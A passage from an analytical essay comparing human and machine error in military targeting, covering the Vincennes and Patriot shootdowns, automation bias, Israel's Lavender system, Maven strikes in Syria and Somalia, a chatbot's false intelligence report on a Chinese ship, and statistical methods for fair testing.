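
Aircraft carry a transponder that answers radio queries with a code, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner sent a civilian-type code throughout its flight, and Aegis recorded no other. But about three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor saw a military code on his console. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so he announced an F-14. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. His console had kept querying the area where he first selected the airliner instead of following the airliner as it flew away. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the military aircraft's reply as far as the ship.

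The supervisor had also checked a timetable of commercial flights, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late. One officer called out that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, raised a hand to show he had heard. From then on, the crew's account of the aircraft differed increasingly from the data.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or later recalled |
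|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Altitude falling |
| 15 | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet, climbing | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10, at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet |
| 8, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet, at a distance of 6 miles |

Later events may have distorted some of the figures the crew remembered. One supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, which was its true altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea. But the captain certainly heard false reports before he fired. Most came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who feared that the gunboats were distracting everyone from the aircraft. He reported its position in every gap on the voice circuit and ended up yelling. His reports were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles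 away. He then began to say that it was losing altitude, although his own console showed it climbing.

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", the effect that Arkin later cited. Under stress and certain that an F-14 was attacking, the coordinator may have rejected numbers that did not fit. Fogarty offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two himself. This is plausible because the airliner was at about 12,000 feet when it was 12 miles away, and anyone who heard "15, 12, 10" as thousands of feet would have thought it was diving. The coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet and 10 miles when the missiles left, which fits Fogarty's explanation. The expectation of an attack could still explain why nobody corrected him.

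Three other crew members supported his belief, but the inquiry could not establish whether they had reached it independently. The ship's senior air-warfare officer then told the captain as a fact that the aircraft was descending. If he had glanced at the console in front of him, he would have seen that it was climbing. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Meanwhile, others on the ship were warning the aircraft by radio and giving its altitude correctly.

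The displays made the mistake harder to catch. Four large screens, each 42 inches square, showed the captain and his main officers every aircraft's position and speed, but could not show changes in altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an officer had to check a small readout on a console and remember the previous reading. Rogers was watching the gunboats and normally left the readout to operators he considered better trained to use it. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, recommended adding the words "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon promised new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and disciplined nobody.

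The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two members of its crew recognised it as a regular airline flight, and the captain judged it no threat. Their task was easier because the aircraft was not flying straight at the Sides and the ship was not in a gun battle. The published timeline contains no message from the Sides passing this judgement to the Vincennes.

American commanders disagreed about whether the false altitude caused the shooting. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it probably made no difference, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. All three were judging their own side's crew, and Crowe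 had been wrong about the descent himself. He first told the public that the airliner was diving outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

The case supports Arkin's point about stress, but it does not show that a machine would have spared the airliner. Aegis had measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but Crowe noted that the system could not identify its type. An operator had marked the airliner as an unknown, presumed enemy. It was heading for the ship and did not answer radio warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with air traffic control. An automatic weapon with a rule to fire at any aircraft that met these conditions could have killed the same 290 people.

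### The Tornado: a wrong label and one minute to decide

The Patriot's main task in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its radar detects and identifies targets and sends the data to a computer station that manages the launch. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer describes the system's operation as automated, with a human override. In 2003 Patriot crews were also allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

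The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how one battery mistook the Tornado for such a missile. The transponder that sends encrypted IFF replies worked when the ground crew tested it before take-off, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation is a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The navigator checked the switches and found them set correctly, so the crew had no reason to use the procedure for aircraft without IFF.

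Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March, the Tornado began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. Its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on many missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The missing IFF reply also contributed to the misidentification.

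The Patriot crew's screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it and received no answer. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew therefore had little chance to find out that friendly aircraft were returning to base along that route.

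The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew, and they had followed their rules of engagement.

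American and British investigators emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a courtesy story on a US military news site, reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot and how the Army used it.

### The F/A-18 and 41,000 friendly flights

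On 2 April, ten days later, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also marked the jet as a missile. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as saying that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. As with the Rangers in Khowst, several observers made the same error, and their agreement seemed to confirm it.

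Some Patriot operators had seen false missiles before. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes the reporter Robert Riggs, who was in a command post when a representative of the manufacturer ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Some of the missiles on the screens did not exist, and others were friendly aircraft. Sometimes the software corrected itself, which is another reason a delay could help.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Over 30 days, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending and probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every missile. When friendly flights so heavily outnumber missiles, even very accurate software can raise nearly as many false alarms as true ones. If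 it recognised all nine missiles and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 5,000, it would produce nine true alarms and about eight false ones, so a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong almost half the time.

The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. But people made the reverse mistake in the same war, when the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

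### How people use a machine's advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine has not flagged it. The Tornado shootdown is usually treated as an example of acting on wrong advice, though "bias" is slightly unfair to the Patriot crew. They did check by sending an IFF query, but the computer had already used the missing reply to choose its label, so their check could only repeat part of its evidence. The officer on the Vincennes did almost the opposite, trusting his colleagues over a computer that was right.

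Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some received advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Participants' answers were also affected by whether the adviser was described as highly competent, which matters for an army that teaches crews to trust a system.

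The participants were members of the public and faced no consequences for mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point, and reports that the military group was less prone to automation bias and had a more accurate view of AI. This is encouraging, but the content of the training matters. The Patriot crew were fully trained, and part of their training was to trust the computer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a badly designed interface can mislead even highly trained pilots.

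Experiments on individuals also can't show how an error spreads through a team, as it did on the Vincennes and between the batteries near Karbala. *What is Human in Judgment?* proposes team experiments partly for this reason, and notes that some risks come from decisions by senior commanders. The Patriot operators did not choose the software's criteria or decide to deploy a battery before its communications equipment arrived.

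### Written rules and learned ones

The Patriot's computer identified missiles by criteria that people had written. The exact criteria are not public, but a simplified version might be:

anti-radiation missile = flying towards the battery AND descending within set limits AND no IFF reply

Investigators can check such a rule one condition at a time. The British board could say that the Tornado met the criteria when it began its descent, that the limits were too broad for Iraq, and that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented the misidentification. Anyone who reads the rule can also see that any friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is in danger when it descends towards a battery.

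Software that learns from data, like the image classifier that mistook a turtle for a rifle, has no such list of conditions. If investigators had saved the software and the radar data, they could rerun the incident, changing one input at a time, such as adding an IFF reply. They would learn what changes the label for this aircraft, but not which other aircraft the software would mislabel. Repairs are also less predictable. Engineers who narrow a limit in a written rule can work out which tracks will get a new label, whereas retraining may correct the Tornado's label and cause an error elsewhere.

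Software trained on recordings of thousands of coalition flights might still make fewer mistakes, because it could learn differences between a landing jet and a missile that a broad rule ignores. But engineers would have few recordings of real anti-radiation missile attacks to train it on.

Misidentifications can also go unexplained even when a system follows written rules. The published summary on the F/A-18 does not explain how anyone mistook the plane for a faster missile, and the Defense Science Board found that the data were often insufficient to establish exact causes. The board was also puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the encrypted IFF system, even though exercises had repeatedly shown that it worked badly.

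*Machine Failing* (2024) questions whether the Vincennes and Patriot cases are opposites, arguing that decisions by procurement officials and contractors during software development raised the risk of an accident in both. It blames the Patriot's malfunction on a wide gap between the Army's users and the programmers. On the Vincennes, the console that kept querying the airport and the screens that didn't show altitude were also design choices. The cases are opposites only in their last few minutes, when the Vincennes crew disregarded correct data and the Patriot crew accepted a wrong label.

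*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, treats brittle and opaque software as a fault of design rather than of operators. It says the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and therefore calls for the military to certify such systems before awarding a contract. Early certification matters more for learned software, because reading the code after a failure may not reveal what went wrong.

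### What the crews could have checked

The Patriot crew had a minute to check the label but almost nothing to check it against. The operators near Karbala had one another's reports, but these repeated the same mistake. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare officer had correct information in front of him. After the first report of a descent, he had perhaps 20 or 30 seconds, which was enough time to glance at the console but not to discuss it at length. The crew of the Sides, who had their own radar picture and were not distracted by a gun battle, recognised the aircraft as an airliner.

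In these cases, a human check could help only if the person had information that did not depend on the original mistake, and enough time to use it. Even then, as the case of the officer on the Vincennes shows, the check may fail if nobody looks at that information. Checking earlier can provide some of the time. After the Tornado's loss, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a test IFF signal with a controller after take-off. The test could have revealed the broken transponder long before a Patriot crew had one minute to decide what the aircraft was.

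## Software proposes, people approve: Gaza and Barisha

In Gaza, the Israeli army used software called Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. An army check had found about one in ten of its choices wrong, and officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a marked person before they authorised a bombing. In the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, the American software Maven correctly detected a van that human observers had missed. A commander then ordered an attack that killed two men, whom the survivor described as farm labourers. Lavender and Maven are decision-support systems, so a person had the chance to stop each attack. In 2026, American officials did stop an operation, the boarding of a Chinese ship, after finding that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

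### How Lavender scored people

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024) published their anonymous accounts in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army decided to target every member of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including the lowest ranks. Investigating so many people by hand would have taken too long, so the army used Lavender.

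Lavender used data from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Engineers trained it on data about known militants to identify features those militants shared. It then searched for the same features in everyone else and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. The number of potential targets varied with the threshold and peaked at 37,000.

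Abraham takes his examples of such features from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book whose anonymous author he identifies as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The book proposes a similar machine without naming Lavender, and its examples include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used features like these, the war would have made them less reliable, because people who flee bombing change addresses and lose or share their phones. Habits that set militants apart in peacetime would have become common among civilians, a change known as distribution shift.

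Lavender's training data was also questionable. An officer who had worked with its developers said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the data. As with Maven's badly labelled drone footage, software trained on such examples will tend to repeat the error and mark other civil defence workers as operatives.

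### What "10 percent wrong" measures

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They concluded that it was right about a person's links to Hamas 90 percent of the time, and the army then approved its lists for general use. If the remaining 10 percent applied to all 37,000 people, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700:

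wrong share of those marked = people wrongly marked ÷ all people marked = 3,700 ÷ 37,000 = 10 percent

This is different from the false positive rate, which divides the same 3,700 people by all the civilians whom Lavender scored. Suppose that 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants and the other 2.26 million were civilians:

false positive rate = 3,700 ÷ 2,260,000 = 0.16 percent

Counting only adult men lowers the denominator to roughly 560,000 and raises the rate to about 0.7 percent. Critics can quote 10 percent and defenders 0.16 percent for the same 3,700 people. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that Lavender made errors "as much as 10% of the time", but it is unclear which of these rates he means. A comparison between Lavender and soldiers is valid only if it uses the same denominator for both.

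Again assuming there were 40,000 militants, Lavender would have correctly marked 33,300 of them and missed 6,700, a false negative rate of about 17 percent. The real figure could be very different, because nobody outside Hamas and Islamic Jihad knows exactly how many members they had.

Even the figure of 3,700 is imprecise. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 7 to 13 percent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The staff who judged the sample also presumably relied on intelligence files rather than visits to the people in it, so false information in a file could have caused errors by both them and the software. The result applied only to the threshold and definitions in use at the time. One officer said that when the army defined militants more broadly, Lavender began to flag police officers and civil defence workers.

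The 3,700 is also not a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and its attacks on homes often killed people who were not on it. The Conversation describes another system, Where's Daddy?, which monitored marked people and alerted the army when they returned home, often to their families. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed officers to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. A militant's children killed in such an attack were victims of collateral damage rather than misidentification, so even perfect accuracy in Lavender would not have prevented their deaths.

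### Twenty seconds and a borrowed phone

The officers told Abraham that the people Lavender typically misidentified included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The phone errors are cases of misassociation, like the one in Kabul. For example, a militant gives his phone to his brother, Lavender keeps linking the phone's records to the militant, and the army bombs the brother's house. One officer said this happened often. Such software could endanger the boy with the bat if he carried his uncle's old phone, even if nobody ever saw the bat.

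Officers did not have to find out why Lavender had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes one source who said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". He normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure that the target was a man. The check made some sense because the military wings had no women. It could reveal a mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother, or if the target was a policeman or a man with the same name as a militant.

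The Patriot crew in 2003 had only a minute and almost no other information, but Lavender's users could have looked at the intelligence behind each name. Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take a hundred analysts 37 days, working ten hours a day. That is feasible in a long war, but the officers described constant pressure to supply more targets. Automation bias may explain why an officer trusted a high score, but the army's policy did not require him to question it.

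One officer defended the software in terms close to Ronald Arkin's. He told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there, including himself, had lost people on 7 October. He said the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. His point about grief is reasonable, since Lavender would not have raised a man's score out of revenge. But people chose the threshold, the length of the check and the number of bystanders they were willing to kill, and they did so soon after the attack. If the machine made killing easier, it may also have weakened the reluctance that leads some people to hold fire.

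### The army's denial

The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. Officers could have spent 20 seconds on each name despite such a rule, so this last statement contradicts the account less directly than it seems to.

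Evidence that emerged a week later makes the broad denial hard to accept. The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200. He described software that started from known members of a group, calculated features of the people around them, ranked the results and applied a threshold. He said his unit had used it to find Hamas missile commanders in Gaza in 2021, and stressed that people made the final decisions. The method closely matches the one the officers described for Lavender, although he was talking about an earlier operation.

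The talk does not confirm the 37,000 names, the 10 percent or the 20 seconds, which still depend on the six officers' accounts. +972 shared those accounts with the Guardian before publication (Fortune, 2024), so the two outlets are not independent sources. The officers may have seen only part of the process, and those who were angry about it may have been more willing to talk. But they were describing their own conduct, and most of what they said was unflattering. No outside body appears to have tested Lavender, and Keating was still citing the 2024 investigation for Lavender's error rate in October 2026.

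### The van in Barisha

Lavender's reported errors were mostly wrong labels, but in Barisha the software appears to have been right. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation published jointly with The Intercept, describes three men driving through the village about 300 metres from the compound. They had finished work at an olive press and bought coffee, and two of them were taking the third, a 35-year-old father of five called Barakat, home.

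Most of the American cameras were watching the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the van, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

Shabibi reconstructed the attack from the story Barakat told NPR in 2019 and from Katrina Manson's 2026 book, which first made Maven's part public. The American military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After an NPR investigation, the military opened a second review but never released the results. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the military had evidence against the men or assumed that anyone driving near the raid was an enemy.

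If Barakat's account is true, the fatal mistake was to treat the van as a threat. Maven had correctly shown a vehicle, but a person had to decide who was in it and why it was there, late at night during a dangerous raid. The commander also had good reason to want the software. If the van had been carrying armed men to rescue Baghdadi, missing it would have been a false negative that could have killed American soldiers.

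The men in the van had been protected because the human observers failed to see it. In the drone footage of a shepherd, by contrast, Maven's quicker detection might have saved a civilian. Better detection can protect people or endanger them, depending on what a commander does when he learns that someone is there.

Better detection can also cause more deaths even if human judgement stays the same. Suppose a force wrongly identifies one in 50 of the civilian vehicles it examines as a threat and attacks them. If its observers notice 100 civilian vehicles, it will attack two. If software raises the total to 300, it will attack six, even though the software labelled every vehicle correctly and people made mistakes at the same rate.

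### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi looked for such an effect in Somalia, where American forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. He used Airwars' records to compare the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises his results. The last row of the table gives deaths per strike.

| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
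|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

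The higher toll per strike is more relevant to accuracy, but it is weak evidence of a change. About nine of the earlier strikes (one in seven) and about 31 of the later ones (one in five) harmed civilians. Even if the risk had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison out of four. A few attacks with many victims can also shift the average number of deaths considerably.

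Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the requirement that commanders have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so part of the "before" period already fell under the looser ones. Another problem, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*, is that the Americans had little reliable information from the ground. A senior Somali security official said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes.

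An attack on 1 April 2018, about four months after Maven's arrival, shows how hard it is to separate these causes. An American drone killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had accepted a lift from some men, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* reports that a secret military inquiry blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting. The team's members considered themselves inexperienced, but the inquiry found that they had followed the rules of engagement. Looser rules, inexperience and bad information could all have contributed, and the published findings do not show whether Maven played any part.

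The counts are uncertain. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars compiles them from official statements, local news, social media and military documents. Several air forces operate over Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars may attribute some of the other countries' attacks to the United States. Shabibi's minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but an earlier Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007. That page counts cases that American forces had confirmed or for which Airwars considered the reporting fair, so Shabibi's analysis probably includes weaker allegations or newly researched cases.

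Official American figures are no better. The military had confirmed five civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that Africa Command, which runs the campaign, had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in 2018 and judged two of them credible. The document and a former commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting every man of fighting age as a combatant. If so, its records would hide misidentifications, much as the Pentagon's may have done at Tokhar.

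Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He does not claim to have shown that it increased harm, and he acknowledges that the other changes contributed. The same numbers are even consistent with Maven having reduced harm. For example, the looser rules alone could have raised the share of strikes that harmed civilians from one in seven to one in four, and Maven could then have lowered it to one in five. Airwars would have recorded the same increase if Maven had caused all of it.

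To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. One exception is a set of strikes in Iraq in February 2024, for which a Central Command official said Maven had helped find the targets. Airwars reports that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. He may have been a bystander at a correctly identified target, so this case does not establish that the software made a mistake.

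Shabibi's finding is still a fair challenge to those who say AI already protects civilians. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but gave no figures in its published reply. Airwars can only count the dead from outside, but the Pentagon could release the data needed to test the claim.

### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in September that the claim was false, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of their four anonymous sources said the claim had "almost started a war".

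Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Readers were used to trusting documents in that format and had no obvious reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

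Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources did not name these officials. Keating notes that the published account also doesn't explain exactly how they found the error, so it is unclear whether they found it through a routine check or because someone happened to become suspicious.

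It is also unclear what kind of error the chatbot made. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* calls it a "hallucinating chatbot", which implies that it invented the nuclear components. It may instead have misread a real entry in the manifest, such as by mistaking an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon did not comment.

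The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes it to the chatbot. Both are defensible, because the analyst passed on the chatbot's answer, apparently without verifying it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies war games at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

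The officials who stopped the operation had advantages over Lavender's users. They were dealing with one ship, and a mistake could have led to a fight with China, so they had strong reason to check again. An officer approving a strike on a junior militant had thousands of other names to get through and would probably have faced no consequences for an error. The officials also went back to the evidence behind the claim, which Lavender's users were not required to do.

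Even so, they looked only after the aircraft had taken off. Officials familiar with the systems told CNN that the American government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information. A source who knew the military's policies said there was no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or fratricide. It might have helped to require the report to state at the top that a chatbot had identified the cargo, since its first readers could then have asked to see the manifest.

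## How human and machine error could be compared fairly

Whether a soldier or a machine makes fewer mistakes can depend on what local civilians carry. Suppose a soldier wrongly fires on 2 percent of the empty-handed civilians he judges and 8 percent of those with a long object, such as a bat or a rake, while a machine wrongly fires on 1 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second. These figures are invented, like those in the other worked examples below.

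The overall error rate depends on how common long objects are:

errors per civilian = (share with empty hands × error rate for empty hands) + (share with long objects × error rate for long objects)

In a town where 10 of every 1,000 civilians carry a long object and the rest have empty hands, the soldier wrongly fires on about 20 people with empty hands and one with a long object, or 21 in total. The machine wrongly fires on about ten with empty hands and four with long objects, or 14 in total. In a farming village at harvest time, half of the people may be carrying tools, and the machine would then wrongly fire on more people than the soldier would.

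| Civilians carrying a long object | Soldier's errors per 1,000 civilians | Machine's errors per 1,000 civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 21 | 14 |
| 3 percent | 22 | 22 |
| 50 percent | 50 | 205 |

To find where the two are level, call the share of people with long objects p and set the error rates equal:

0.02 × (1 − p) + 0.08 × p = 0.01 × (1 − p) + 0.40 × p

This gives p = 0.01 ÷ 0.33, or about 3 percent. A manufacturer who tested the machine in the town could truthfully advertise that it makes a third fewer errors than a soldier, while a critic who tested it at harvest could truthfully report that it makes four times as many.

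In both places, the soldier has an 8 percent chance of shooting the boy with the bat, and the machine has a 40 percent chance. The machine is five times as likely to shoot him even in the town, where it makes fewer errors overall. Using it there would spare about ten people with empty hands but shoot about three more people carrying long objects. Some people would accept this because fewer people would be shot in total, while others would object that it shifts the danger onto farmers and children.

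Testers can make this choice visible by publishing a separate error rate for each kind of person and object. An army could then work out the average error rate for the place where it plans to use the weapon. It would still have to know what share of people there carry tools, and that share could pass 3 percent within days of the harvest starting.

### One fault in a hundred weapons

Weapons with the same average error rate can also differ in whether they fail one at a time or all together. Suppose an army sends out 100 weapons, and each has a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes it attack civilians on its first mission. The expected number of failures is one, whether the faults occur independently or would come from a single software mistake present in either all of the weapons or none.

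If the faults are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that no weapon fails, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. The chance that all 100 fail is practically zero. With a shared fault, there is a 99 percent chance that none fails and a 1 percent chance that all 100 do.

Real weapons would probably fall somewhere between these extremes, since they may share software but have different sensors or see different streets. Statisticians measure how widely the number of failures varies around its average with the standard deviation:

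standard deviation = √[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)]

n is the number of weapons, p is each weapon's chance of failing, and ρ is the correlation between failures, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the weapons always fail together. For these 100 weapons, the standard deviation is about 1 when ρ is 0 and about 10 when ρ is 1. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises it to 3.3.

Tests can easily miss a shared fault, because testing 100 copies of one program in the same conditions provides little more evidence than testing one. If the army sent out all 100 weapons once, it would have a 99% chance of seeing no failures, and it might mistake that result for strong evidence of safety.

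Soldiers make correlated errors too, for example when they all hear the same mistaken briefing. But they differ in eyesight, experience and temperament, so one of them may refuse to believe the briefing. Copies of a program have no such differences unless somebody builds them in.

Defenders can reply that a shared fault has a shared remedy. Engineers can correct it once and update every weapon overnight, whereas the reforms in Afghanistan took a year to reduce civilian harm by 20 percent. This is a strong argument, provided that somebody notices the fault quickly:

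errors before the correction = number of weapons × errors per weapon per day × days until the update

If 100 weapons each make one wrong attack a day and an update to fix the fault takes three days, they will make 300 wrong attacks before it arrives. The delay could be much longer if the army records the dead as fighters, as American forces apparently did at Tokhar. A drone without a radio link, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, cannot report a problem or receive a correction in flight. An update can also put a new fault into every weapon at once.

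An army could limit the damage by updating a few weapons at a time and watching what they do. Buying software from several makers would help only if the programs failed on different scenes.

### What a trial has to fix

In *Beyond the Ban*, political scientist Lena Trabucco and international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller propose a research programme for comparing autonomous weapons with real soldiers. For each rule of the law of war, researchers would list the mental tasks that obeying it requires, then measure how well machines and soldiers perform them now. They would also estimate how much both could improve and identify the situations in which each does better.

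In one example, a civilian truck loaded with building supplies is parked where enemy forces operate. To spare it, the observer must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck rather than a tank, that it is civilian, and that it carries building supplies rather than ammunition. Recording the answer at each step would show where an observer goes wrong. If an observer got each step right 95 percent of the time and the errors were independent, they would get all four right only about 81 percent of the time.

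Accuracy at one step in good conditions is weak evidence of accuracy on the whole task. Trabucco and Heller cite PatScan, a security system that detects weapons on people passing through a doorway or turnstile and identifies the type with nearly 95 percent accuracy. A system trying to identify what a boy is holding on a distant street would not have such controlled conditions.

A fair trial has to give soldiers and machines the same scenes, sensors, time and rules of engagement. It also needs enough non-targets and a record of how much harm each error would do.

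The choice of scenes can decide the result. Trabucco and Heller's other example is a real incident in which American soldiers mistook a group of girls cutting grass in Kunar for fighters. A trial would favor machines if it used only famous human mistakes like this one, and people if it used only altered turtles. Testers could instead draw scenes at random from ordinary patrols and add a separate set of difficult ones. They should keep the scenes secret from the developers, who might otherwise train the software on them, and let an opposing team try to deceive both the people and the machines.

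Giving a soldier and a machine the same video tests how well each interprets it. In the field, though, the machine might also have radar or an infrared camera that the soldier lacks. An army deciding what to buy may want to compare the two with their normal equipment, but any advantage the machine showed would then be partly due to its sensors. Running both tests separately would avoid confusing better sensors with better interpretation.

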